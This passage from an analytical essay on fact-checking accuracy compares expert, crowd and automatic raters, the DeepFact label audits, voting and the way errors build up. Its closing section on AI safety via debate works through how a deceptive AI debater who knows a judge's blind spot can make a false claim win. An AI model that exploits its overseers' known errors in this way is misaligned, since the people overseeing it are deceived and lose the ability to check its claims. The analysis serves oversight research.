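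Counting only sampling error, the 95% confidence interval for the 60.8% figure is about 53% to 69%, and the small number of experts makes the real uncertainty larger. Even so, most other judges would probably do worse on the same claims, because the researchers chose these experts for their knowledge of the exact topic and let them pick the reports they felt surest about. The experts also reported high confidence in their answers, so asking how sure they were might not have identified many of the mistakes.

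In an earlier pilot, the researchers checked reports on AI themselves and found that even a slight mismatch of expertise made people slower and less accurate. For example, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning struggled with a report on models that look up documents. Adding a second checker helped less than expected, because a person from a neighboring specialty often deferred to the first. They also found that people checked the first few claims carefully and then lost focus. These observations, for which the researchers give no numbers, suggest that assigning several experts to each claim could raise agreement without raising accuracy.

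### Reviewing an AI's answer

The researchers then tried a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. An AI checker labels every claim. If its label differs from the current one, it must submit evidence and reasoning. The expert compares these with the case for the current label and changes the label only if the AI's case is stronger.

The experts reviewed AI answers in three rounds. In the first, the answers came from an AI agent running on GPT-4.1, and the experts' accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4%. In the second, the answers came from a checker the researchers had built, also running on GPT-4.1, and accuracy reached about 86%. The third round used the same checker with GPT-5, and accuracy reached 90.9%. The experts didn't know how good each AI was, and the researchers warned them that both the AI's answers and the experts' own contained errors.

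Amazon's blog post about the study, *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, attributes the improvement to the difference between the two tasks. An expert who starts from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, whereas one who reviews a dispute can concentrate on comparing two written cases.

### When did the experts follow the AI?

*DeepFact* breaks the test claims down by whether the expert was right at first, whether the AI was right, and whether the expert was right after the review. The shares add up to the accuracy after the first audit round, so they seem to describe that round only. The counts are worked out from the published percentages:

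| Expert at first | AI | Expert after review | Share | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |

The experts and the AI disagreed on 63 claims. The AI was right on 40, and the experts accepted its correction on 32 of those. The experts were initially right on the other 23 and switched to the AI's wrong answer on only four. After review, they were therefore right on 51 of the 63 claims (81%). They would have been right on 40 (63%) if they had always sided with the AI, and on 23 (37%) if they had always kept their first answer. This shows that they weighed the evidence rather than simply deferring to the AI.

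In 16 cases, both sides started with the wrong label, and the experts corrected none of them. This is weak evidence about the experts' ability, because the procedure, like the re-check of SAFE's disputes, skipped claims on which both sides agreed. A later, stronger AI can reopen such a case. Only 13 test claims were still mislabeled after the third round, so at least three of the 16 had been corrected by then.

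The experts and the AI were both wrong on sixteen of the test claims, or about 11%. This is about what we would expect if their errors were unrelated, since the experts were wrong on 39% of the claims and the AI on 27%. The result is encouraging for pairing people with AI, though it comes from one AI and a small number of claims.

On the 39 claims that the AI got wrong, the experts' accuracy fell from 59% (23 claims) before the review to 49% (19 claims) afterwards. On the 104 claims that the AI got right, their accuracy rose from 62% to 92%. Jain and colleagues found much the same pattern when they showed online raters an AI's reasoning and verdicts. The overall gain was larger in *DeepFact*, partly because its AI was right on 73% of the claims, compared with 60.5% in Jain and colleagues' study. If the AI had been wrong on most claims, the same pattern could have lowered the experts' overall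 accuracy.

### How much of the gain came from reviewing?

The experts in *DeepFact* saw the same claims in every round. By the third audit, they had spent many hours with each report and its sources, and some would probably have noticed their own mistakes without any help. No group rechecked its answers without an AI, so the effect of rechecking alone is unknown. In the study by Jain and colleagues, practice seemed to explain much of an apparent benefit from AI assistance.

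The AI also changed from round to round, so the rise from 80.4% to 90.9% could reflect better AI, more familiarity with the claims, or more practice at judging disputes. The researchers report a statistically significant gain between the second and third audits (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points). A few unusual reports are therefore unlikely to explain that gain, but the result doesn't identify its cause.

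In another experiment, the researchers had AI checkers review each other's answers. The answers were always more accurate after review, and it made little difference whether the weaker or the stronger checker did the reviewing. The researchers conclude that the available evidence limits accuracy more than skill at settling disputes does. If that is also true of people, the experts did badly at first mainly because they failed to find the relevant evidence. But judging skill must have played some part, since the experts left eight of their own errors in place even after seeing a correct case for changing them.

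On the test set, the original labeling took 65.5% of the experts' total time, and the three audits took the other 34.5%. The number of claims that needed attention fell from 621 in the original labeling to 361, 247 and 182 in the successive audits. The first audit took a little over half as long per claim as the original labeling, and the later two took about 30% as long.

At the experts' average pay of about $30 an hour, 400 hours would still cost about $12,000 for a benchmark of 944 sentences. The first round is also necessary, because the AI can only challenge existing labels.

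Experts could do less work by reviewing only some of the disputes, but accuracy would fall. The researchers used the experts' existing decisions to calculate what would have happened if they had reviewed only a random share of disputes in each round. Final accuracy was 85.3% with half of the disputes reviewed and 89.5% with three quarters, compared with 90.9% with all of them. The researchers also tested changing a label only when an expert and an AI reviewer both agreed to the change. This raised accuracy slightly in the second round and lowered it slightly in the third, so requiring agreement seems to have blocked about as many good corrections as bad ones.

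### Specialists often disagree with each other

Other studies of specialists have no hidden test claims and report only how often the specialists agreed. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) had two medical doctors check 129 atomic facts from AI-written conclusions against full Cochrane reviews, which summarize the medical research on a question. The doctors agreed on 69% of the facts, with a kappa of 0.52. If they chose among three labels and erred independently and equally often, each was wrong on about 18% of facts. But some of their disagreements may have been over whether a review contradicted a fact or just failed to support it, which wouldn't matter to someone deciding whether to accept the fact. The doctors agreed more often when they only had to say whether a single paragraph covered a fact, so the length of the source and the number of labels probably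 made the main task harder.

Agreement was lower still on news. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists with fact-checking experience judge about 300 claims from chatbots' answers to political questions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.51. It was 0.47 on an earlier set of about 200 claims. Specialists agreed much more closely on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72) than on whether a claim was true.

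The alpha of 0.39 is low partly because most claims received the same label. Wilde and colleagues chose their test claims so that a fifth were unsupported. If two experts each marked a fifth of the claims false, this alpha implies that they agreed on about 80% of all claims, but that when one called a claim false, the other agreed only about half the time. One label also dominated in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), where annotators agreed on 72% of their verdicts about scientific claims but kappa was just 0.30.

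Wilde and colleagues found from the experts' written reasons that most disagreements were over how strictly to apply the standard rather than over the facts. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts can find the same statements by the same governments and still disagree about whether they add up to "most states". Wilde and colleagues don't say how many disagreements were of this kind. In FActScore, strictness explained only about a tenth of disagreements, but its texts were biographies, which contain fewer claims about what most countries think.

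The rules should have settled many of these cases. Experts were to answer "false" only if clear evidence contradicted a claim, and "true" if the claim was ambiguous or open to legitimate disagreement. FActScore's rule is almost the opposite, because it treats a claim without evidence as "not supported". But experts still have to decide whether the evidence against a claim is clear enough, so there are still borderline cases, though different ones. A more senior expert settled the remaining disagreements, and those decisions became the reference labels.

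Wilde and colleagues work mainly for Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots. In *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI promotes its proprietary AI judges as a way to apply expert judgment to thousands of answers. The company therefore has an interest in showing that experts share a consistent standard, which makes the low agreement on factual claims more believable.

Some of the experts' labels also seem to have been too lenient. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and Forum AI's automatic judge had marked false. In 60% of these cases, they found that the judge was right or that the claim had a real ambiguity or a technical flaw. For example, a chatbot said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, though some were still in place. An expert may accept this as broadly correct, but it is false under the rules. The 60% combines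 clear mistakes with debatable claims, so it doesn't show how many of the experts' labels were wrong.

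## Are automatic raters now better judges of single claims than people?

The best automatic raters are better than people working alone at judging claims that take a lot of searching. When the evidence is already at hand, they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. They seem to do worse on news claims where the verdict depends on how strictly one reads the wording. All these comparisons use human labels that are partly wrong, and researchers now use raters to help correct those labels.

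### Right on average, wrong on single claims

False acceptances and false rejections offset each other in a text's average score. If FA is the share of all claims falsely accepted and FR the share falsely rejected, the rater's score is off by FA − FR, but the rater is wrong on FA + FR of the claims.

Two of the raters that Min and colleagues built in 2023 show the difference. Both read Wikipedia passages, but one used ChatGPT as the judge, while the other combined a small LLaMA model with a second check based on word probabilities. These are their results on ChatGPT's biographies:

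| | LLaMA-based rater | ChatGPT-based rater |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the average score | 0.4 points | 6.8 points |
| F1 on unsupported facts | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| False acceptances (estimate) | 12% of facts | 11% of facts |
| False rejections (estimate) | 12% of facts | 4% of facts |

The estimates follow from the other two rows and the human score of 58.3%. They are rough because the average score weights each biography equally, while F1 weights each fact equally. By these estimates, the LLaMA-based rater was wrong on about 24% of facts, but its errors canceled out in the average score. The ChatGPT-based rater was wrong on about 15%, but its score was too high because most of its errors were accepting facts it should have rejected.

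Errors that cancel on one set of texts may not cancel on another. Suppose a rater accepts 30% of unsupported claims and rejects 20% of supported ones. If 60% of a text's claims are supported, each kind of error affects 12% of claims, so the score is right. If 80% are supported, false acceptances fall to 6% and false rejections rise to 16%, so the score is ten points too low. The LLaMA-based rater's score was similarly 9.9 points too low on PerplexityAI's more accurate biographies.

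Researchers can correct an automatic rater's average score if they know its false-positive and false-negative rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates these rates from a sample that people have also labeled. The correction helps when comparing chatbots, but it doesn't help with judging single claims because it doesn't change any individual label.

Lage and Ostermann also tested their rebuilt rater only on averages. Its scores for ten language models correlated at over 0.99 with those of each of the two original raters. But it gave GPT-4 50.1%, while the ChatGPT-based rater gave it 73.1% and the LLaMA-based one gave it 59.9%. The raters largely agree on which models are more factual, but they can't all be right about what share of GPT-4's claims are supported.

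### Why raters that read extracts reject good claims

*DeepFact* compares raters claim by claim on its 621 test sentences from AI-written research reports. All but the last row of this table used the same language model, GPT-4.1:

| Rater | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | 23% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | 20% |
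| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | 75% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | 23% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | 20% |

About 60% of the test claims are supported, so a rater that accepted every claim would score about 60%. SAFE, VeriScore and two similar raters all scored lower, with the best at 58.5%. Yet SAFE had matched 84% of the majority labels on the biographies that Zhao and colleagues had students check.

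SAFE and VeriScore check claims against the short extracts that a search engine shows under each result. This often works for a fact like a birthplace, which one line can settle. But a sentence in a research report may combine a figure from a table with a condition from the methods section, or compare two papers. No single extract covers the whole sentence, and these raters usually label a sentence "unsupported" when they can't find the evidence.

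GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that *DeepFact* adapted for checking claims, has the opposite fault. It often accepts a claim because it has found documents on the same topic, and searching more deeply didn't help. DeepFact-Eval avoids much of this error by checking the documents for the specific details in the claim.

DeepFact-Eval's advantage over SAFE comes almost entirely from accepting more supported claims. Even with GPT-5, it accepted about a fifth of the unsupported claims, the same share as SAFE. It is still a much better judge, because SAFE limited its false acceptances by rejecting most claims of both kinds. But a leaf judge who relied on DeepFact-Eval would miss many errors.

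Other studies also find that a rater's accuracy depends heavily on the evidence it reads. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini check claims against the documents that reports cited. When it checked ten claims at a time, its F1 against expert labels was 90.9 with the full documents and 83.1 with only the passages that seemed relevant. The excerpts cost about a quarter as much, and Han and colleagues used them in their final version, though in batches of 20 claims, where using excerpts lowered F1 by less. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that giving models the correct evidence, instead of evidence found by search, raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. In one of its tests, a leading commercial model did worse with evidence found by search than with none.

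### Repairing the labels changed the rankings

Seo and colleagues scored nine raters before and after they corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous examples from their 14 datasets. The scores are averages of the F1 for supported and for unsupported statements, and these are the five highest-ranked raters:

| Rater | Original labels | Repaired labels | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | Stayed 1st |
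| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2nd to 5th |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3rd to 2nd |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4th to 3rd |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5th to 4th |

MiniCheck is a small model trained for fact-checking. It narrowly beat o1, a much larger general model, on the original labels but was more than four points behind on the repaired ones. Part of its lead on the original labels came from the ambiguous examples, where it scored 30.9 and o1 scored 9.4. Seo and colleagues suspect that each dataset has its own conventions for labeling borderline cases. If so, MiniCheck may have scored higher by matching those conventions rather than by checking claims against the documents better.

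Correcting the labels this way could have favored large general models. A label was reviewed only if at least one of four such models gave a different label, so an error that only MiniCheck detected would have stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but two of them came from OpenAI, which also makes o1, and related models may produce similar labels.

But MiniCheck's results on different kinds of claim suggest its weakness is real. It was fairly close to o1 on scientific claims. On Hover, whose claims require several documents to check, it scored 74.9, compared with 85.3 for o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt. On CoverBench's complex claims, the scores were 59.3 and 75.1. When Seo and colleagues added examples of multi-step reasoning to the training data of another small model, its CoverBench score rose from 58.5 to 66.0.

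Eleven of the 14 datasets came from LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard that developers still use. *GauntletScore* (2026) tests a new checker on it. The checker's developers stopped changing the program before the first test claim and ran it only once on each claim. This prevents them from tuning the program to the test, but it doesn't correct wrong labels.

### How label errors limit a rater's score

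The formula for the paid online raters' measured accuracy also applies to automatic raters. If a share h of the reference labels is wrong and errors are independent, a rater with true accuracy a scores a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h. A rater that is right 95% of the time, scored against labels that are 10% wrong, gets

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, or 86%.

If 10% of the labels are wrong (h = 0.1), a perfect rater would score only 90%. Label errors also multiply the differences between raters by 1 − 2h, so a true gap of five points would show up as four. At h = 0.5, every rater would score 50%, regardless of its accuracy.

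When a test uses human labels as the correct answers, a less accurate rater can outscore a more accurate one by making the same errors as the people who labeled the data. For example, a rater that is right only 90% of the time but makes exactly the same mistakes as those people will score 100%, 14 points higher than the rater that is right 95% of the time.

A rater's measured score alone often leaves a wide range for its true accuracy, because some of the labels it is scored against are wrong. In *DeepFact*, 9.1% of the hidden test claims still had the wrong label after the final audit. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 matched 87.2% of all the labels. If the same share of those labels is wrong, its true accuracy is between about 78%, if it matched every wrong label, and about 96%, if it matched none of them. The formula for independent errors gives about 95%, which is probably too high. Experts had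 already reviewed the claims where the rater differed from the labels and corrected many of the wrong ones, so the wrong labels that remain are more likely to be ones it matched.

Two papers describe ways to correct for imperfect labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover a rater's true error rates when the human error rates are known. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the rate at which automatic labels match human ones to estimate how a system would score against the human labels. Both methods assume a form of independence that shared errors would violate. The human error rates are also uncertain. For example, Min and colleagues' estimate that 10% of "not supported" labels were wrong is based on three cases. If that estimate is right, a perfect rater scored against those labels would seem to accept 10% of the unsupported claims.

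### Raters help correct the labels used to test them

Researchers judge automatic raters by how well they match human labels, then use the raters to find mistakes in those labels and judge them again on the corrected version. This is circular but reasonable, because otherwise a rater's correct answers would still count as errors where the human label is wrong. People also make the final decision in most of these audits, and many of the corrections are easy to confirm once someone has pointed out the relevant passage.

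*DeepFact* offers the best evidence that the process works. The answers to its hidden test claims were fixed in advance, so no rater's argument could change them, and the experts' accuracy on those claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. None of the competing raters beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims, which supports its top ranking but not the exact size of its lead.

The main objection is that most audits review only the claims on which the rater and the label disagree. Correcting one of these labels turns an apparent error by the rater into a correct answer, so the audit can raise the rater's score but not lower it. On SciFact, for example, if 5% of the labels that DeepFact-Eval agreed with were also wrong, its accuracy after the audit should be about 90.5%, not 94.7%.

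DeepFact-Eval also helped shape the labels in its own benchmark. In the last audit, experts reviewed 182 of the 621 claims. If those were all the claims on which the GPT-5 version disagreed with the existing label, its agreement with the labels rose from 71% before the audit to 87.2% afterwards. The true increase was probably smaller, because some disagreements may have been over whether a claim was contradicted or inconclusive, which doesn't affect the two-label score. Much of the increase was justified, given how much the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims improved, but SAFE and VeriScore were never used to challenge labels.

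The developers acknowledge that repeated updates could adapt the benchmark to a rater's reasoning style or search habits, and they plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

Shared evidence can cause the same problem even if no rater changes a label. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, VeriScore matched people's verdicts on scientific claims 69% of the time, almost as often as two people matched each other (72%). But the annotators had relied mainly on VeriScore's search extracts. The researchers warn that this may explain the agreement, since the same misleading extract can cause both the program and a person to err.

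In *CAAFC* (2026), three outside postgraduate volunteers judged claims using only the written evidence they were given. Their majority verdicts almost always matched the language models' unanimous labels (kappa = 0.946). But the check barely tested whether anyone had found the right evidence, and claims on which all the models agree are also more likely to be easy.

Repaired labels are good enough to show that DeepFact-Eval is better than SAFE on research reports, because these problems could not easily produce a gap of about 30 points. They are much weaker evidence for a difference of two or three points, or for the claim that a rater is right 95% of the time.

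### Where people still do better

Several comparisons from 2026 gave newer models and people the same evidence. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether quotations supported 70 clinical claims. The AI judge agreed with one annotator on 91.4% of the claims and with the other on 88.6%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 91.4%. The judge was stricter in all 14 of its disagreements with the annotators.

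*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found more variation in how often models agree with people. Three recent models matched one annotator on 90% to 95% of about 100 claims and the other on 80% to 90% of a different set. The two annotators agreed with each other on 88% of the 49 claims they both labeled. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator accepted, mostly because it was stricter about exaggeration. Grok 4.1 Fast agreed least often with both annotators and was more often too lenient than too strict.

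These figures suggest that, with the evidence at hand, a good model agrees with a person about as well as another person would. They don't show whether the models or the people were more accurate.

People seem to have an advantage on claims with loose or incomplete support. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the researchers judged whether web evidence supported a sample of claims, without seeing the labels from VeriScore, an automatic rater. On the claims where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A person could save effort by re-checking only the claims VeriScore rejects, as long as it doesn't accept too many unsupported ones.

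Automatic raters also tend to reject too many claims in news. Wilde and colleagues built a judge from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 that could search the web. Its published scores imply that it caught about 77% of the unsupported claims but also rejected about 27% of the supported ones. It matched the experts' final labels 74% of the time. If two experts judged each claim and agreed on about 80% of them, the average expert matched the final labels about 90% of the time. This comparison favors the experts because their answers determined most of those labels.

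Some of the experts' advantage probably comes from a shared sense of what counts as close enough. Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible, including many on claims that experts had accepted. The experts were better than the judge at predicting which claims other experts would accept, but it is less clear that they were better at spotting false ones.

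The choice of model also matters in specialized fields. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) compared two AI judges with two biotechnology students on 100 biomedical answers, many chosen for their difficulty. One judge's verdicts rarely matched either student's, while the other's matched much better. The researchers therefore based their main results on the students' shared verdicts and didn't use either model to settle the students' disagreements.

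Jain and colleagues found that paid online raters also did better than an AI on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. On the hidden test claims in *DeepFact*, however, the first AI agent was right on 73% and unaided specialists on 61%. The agent probably did better because finding the planted errors took so much reading.

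## Do more judges or more checks cancel the errors?

Adding judges cancels out errors that people make independently, such as misreading a date or skipping a page. It does little about claims that mislead most people, and the online raters in the Google DeepMind study seem to have encountered many such claims. When a conclusion rests on many claims, the harm from the remaining errors depends on how those claims support it.

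### Several judges on one claim

Suppose an odd number of judges, n, vote on a claim, and each is right with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. For five judges who are each right 75.1% of the time, there is a 26.3% chance that exactly three are right, 39.6% that four are, and 23.9% that all five are. This adds up to about 90%.

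The first-wave raters hired by Jain and colleagues reached only 80.6% by majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Even the 84.7% reported in the appendix is well short of 90%.

The formula assumes that raters err independently and that every claim is equally hard. If some claims are much harder than others, voting helps less, even if the raters never communicate. In each row of this table, a single rater is right 75% of the time:

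| Mix of claims | Three raters | Five raters | Very many raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are right 75% of the time on every claim | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| Raters are right 80% of the time on nine tenths of claims and 30% on the rest | 83% | 86% | 90% |
| Raters are right 90% of the time on four fifths of claims and 15% on the rest | 79% | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, five votes raise accuracy on the easy claims from 90% to 99% but lower it on the hard claims, where most people are wrong, from 15% to under 3%. With enough raters, the majority is right on exactly the claims that most people judge correctly, so its accuracy in this example can't exceed 80%.

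Two raters would agree on about 63% of claims in the first row and 81% in the last, although they are equally accurate in both. The 81% is close to the 80.6% that Jain and colleagues measured, though other mixes would fit too.

Ties probably explain a little of the shortfall, because Jain and colleagues counted a tied vote as "inaccurate". Under that rule, a vote among six independent raters who are each right 75.1% of the time would be right on 96% of inaccurate sentences but only 83% of accurate ones. If most of the sentences were accurate, ties could account for a few percentage points of the shortfall.

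Voting helped the practiced raters in the later wave even less, raising their accuracy from 82.7% to 85.8%. Three independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have reached 92%.

Raters who saw the AI's evidence gained more, from 75.1% to 84.5% on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. The evidence may have prevented some mistakes they would otherwise have shared. But these were different sentences, and if the appendix's 84.7% is the right figure for the first wave, there is no difference to explain.

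Asking the same judge many times helps even less. The AI rater in this study gave an average of 33 usable verdicts per sentence. If the verdicts were independent and each had a 75% chance of being right, a 20-to-13 split would favor the majority answer by 3^7, or about 2,200 to 1, assuming both answers were equally likely beforehand. But when no more than 62% of the verdicts agreed, the majority answer was right only 60.5% of the time. The verdicts were far from independent because they all came from one model with the same training and search tool.

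Adding a different kind of judge should help more, but people and AI share some errors too. Unassisted raters in one wave were right on 71.3% of the low-confidence sentences that the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, these figures would have been about equal.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose having two AI systems argue before a human judge. They worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. As one remedy, they suggest a majority vote of randomly chosen judges. This should correct errors caused by a belief that only a few judges hold, but not by one that most share. They also suggest giving better judges more weight, and identifying them partly by comparing their verdicts with a majority vote. On claims that mislead most people,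 that comparison would penalize the few judges who are right. An independent test of judging skill, which they also mention, avoids this problem.

### When every claim has to hold

Some conclusions, such as those of a proof, depend on every supporting claim being true. If a judge errs independently on each of n claims with probability e, the chance that all n verdicts are right is (1 − e)^n. For 20 claims, that chance is 36% at a 5% error rate and 0.3% at 25%.

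A wrong verdict on a claim doesn't always lead to a wrong decision about the argument. Suppose an overseer accepts an argument only if the judge accepts all 20 claims, and the judge errs 5% of the time on both true and false claims. A sound argument passes 36% of the time. An argument with one false claim passes only if the judge wrongly accepts that claim and rightly accepts the other 19, which happens 1.9% of the time (0.05 × 0.95^19). The rule rejects nearly all bad arguments, but also almost two thirds of good ones. At a 25% error rate, it would accept almost no arguments, good or bad.

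To pass 90% of sound 20-claim arguments, the judge could wrongly reject only about 0.5% of supported claims. Even FEVER's annotators, who worked with unusually clear claims, mislabeled 1.8% of them.

Extra judges would help a lot if their errors were independent. If each judge errs on 5% of claims, a majority of three would be wrong on 0.7% of claims, and 86% of sound arguments would pass. With five judges, 98% would pass. But if nearly everyone misjudges the same 5% of claims, the pass rate stays close to 36% however many judges vote.

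The 36% also holds only if errors on different claims are independent. A judge who misunderstands a subject will probably get several claims in the same argument wrong, so for the same average error rate, more of the other arguments will be free of errors. For example, if the judge errs on 2% of claims in half of the arguments and 8% in the other half, the average is still 5%, but all 20 verdicts are right in 43% of arguments. With a 5% average, the share of error-free arguments could be as high as 95%, if the judge gets every claim wrong in 5% of arguments, or as low as zero, if the judge gets one claim wrong in each argument.

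### What happened when researchers split tasks up

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of errors building up through a tree of tasks. A program split each novel into short sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each section, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People rated the whole-book summaries well below the summaries from any individual step. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors accumulating at each level.

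The model, not the judges, made these errors, but the setup shows how a judge could miss them. People rating a single step compared the summary only with the text the model had been given, not with the whole book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, which the model reported as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he was asking her to dance. Any number of careful judges could accept this mistake if they saw only that passage. A judge at the next level up would see only the summary and have no reason to doubt the proposal.

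One advantage of splitting is that someone who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it back through the tree to the original passage, which is much faster than rereading the book.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, measured more directly how wrong labels on small claims affect the verdict on a larger one. They took 399 complex claims from tweets about breaking news and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. PhD students labeled each sub-claim and marked the passages that settled it. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each full claim was true or false. Without any splitting, it scored an F1 of 0.564. With splitting, its score depended on both the labels and the evidence:

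| Labels on the sub-claims | Each sub-claim with its own evidence | All the evidence repeated for each sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.596 | 0.434 |
| None | 0.549 | 0.581 |

The predicted labels had an F1 of only 0.57. Yet when each sub-claim came with the right passages, these labels lowered the final score by just 0.03, less than the variation between runs. When the model had to work from all the evidence at once, it scored far lower with the same kind of labels than it did without splitting the claim.

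So errors on small claims don't always multiply as the formula for 20 claims suggests. The formula assumes an overseer who follows every label, but Qwen3-14B also saw the evidence and could disregard a label that didn't fit. This was probably easier when the relevant passage was next to each sub-claim. But people had picked out those passages, which is much of the work an overseer would want to avoid.

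Akhter and colleagues also compared Qwen3-14B's labels with those of a smaller program that answered "unverified" more often (35% of the time instead of 16%). The smaller program did much worse on the sub-claims, with an F1 of 0.46, but its labels led to almost the same final score (0.584) when each sub-claim had its own evidence. Akhter and colleagues conclude that an "unverified" label spreads less error than a confident wrong one. This is plausible, but the final score varied by about 0.12 between runs, and the smaller program caught only 4% of the false sub-claims.

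Splitting a claim into atomic facts sometimes adds expense without improving accuracy. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested the rule that a statement counts as supported only if all of its atomic facts are supported. Most statements had two to four facts. The rule barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller checkers, but it cost two to four times as much. The individual facts may have been easier to judge than the whole statement, which would offset the extra chances to make a mistake.

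Splitting may do more good than harm when claims contain more facts. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) reports that the benefit grew with the number of sub-claims, although splitting slightly hurt accuracy on the simplest claims in one of its two datasets. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting lowered accuracy on claims about numbers, mainly because some sub-questions distracted the model from what the claim said. Judging those sub-questions more carefully would not fix this, because they are the wrong questions to ask.

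### Errors in an average

An average such as factual precision tolerates wrong verdicts much better. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are supported, and a judge wrongly rejects 10% of the supported claims and wrongly accepts 30% of the unsupported ones:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Unsupported | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The measured score is 78%, two points below the true score of 80%. But eight of the 22 rejected claims, or 36%, were actually supported, so someone who deleted every rejected claim would lose a lot of good information.

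Having a second judge re-check the rejected claims reduces the number of wrong labels but can make the score less accurate. If the second judge has the same error rates and errs independently, it accepts about seven of the eight wrongly rejected claims and about four of the 14 that the first judge was right to reject. The number of wrong labels falls from 14 to 11, but the score rises to 89%, nine points above the truth. The first score was close only because wrong rejections and wrong acceptances nearly canceled out, and the second check removed most of the wrong rejections.

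The 78% and the 36% are expected values, so they hold even if errors are not independent across claims. Independence affects how far a particular result is likely to fall from them. With 20 claims and independent errors, the judge's mistakes typically move the score by seven or eight points in either direction. With 2,000 claims, they typically move it by less than one point, but the score still settles around 78%, not 80%, because adding claims reduces random error but not bias.

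If errors are clustered, extra claims also reduce the random error more slowly. When each annotator labels m claims and the correlation between errors on any two of them is ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

FActScore's annotators labeled about 100 facts per batch. Even a correlation of 0.05 within a batch would multiply the variance by about six, so 2,000 labels from 20 such batches would be only as informative as about 340 independent ones. Having many annotators label a few claims each would therefore be better than having a few annotators label many.

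### A debate that ends at one claim

Debate lets a judge avoid checking most of the claims. The full case for an answer may be a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but Irving and colleagues argue that judging a single path through it is enough if two strong debaters choose the path. A debater who spots a false claim can attack it directly, and one flaw is enough to win. If an honest opponent can't find a flaw worth attacking, that is evidence the rest of the tree is sound.

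Their example is counting the prime numbers in a huge range. Alice states the total and the number in each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of her figures for the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add up the counts along the way and check whether that one number is prime. For a range of about a million numbers, this takes 20 rounds.

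If the judge has a 5% chance of being wrong about the final number, and the debaters have no idea which numbers the judge finds confusing, the debate goes wrong about 5% of the time. Checking every number would give the judge a million chances to make a mistake. But a dishonest debater who knows the judge's weak spots can do much better. Suppose the range is 0 to 127, and Alice knows that the judge thinks 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13). She claims one prime too many and always puts the extra one in the half that contains 91:

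| Range in dispute | Actual number of primes | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0–127 | 31 | 32 |
| 64–127 | 13 | 14 |
| 64–95 | 6 | 7 |
| 80–95 | 2 | 3 |
| 88–95 | 1 | 2 |
| 88–91 | 1 | 2 |
| 90–91 | 0 | 1 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 |

Bob identifies the false half every time, which leads him to the one number the judge gets wrong. Alice wins even though the judge is right about the other 127.

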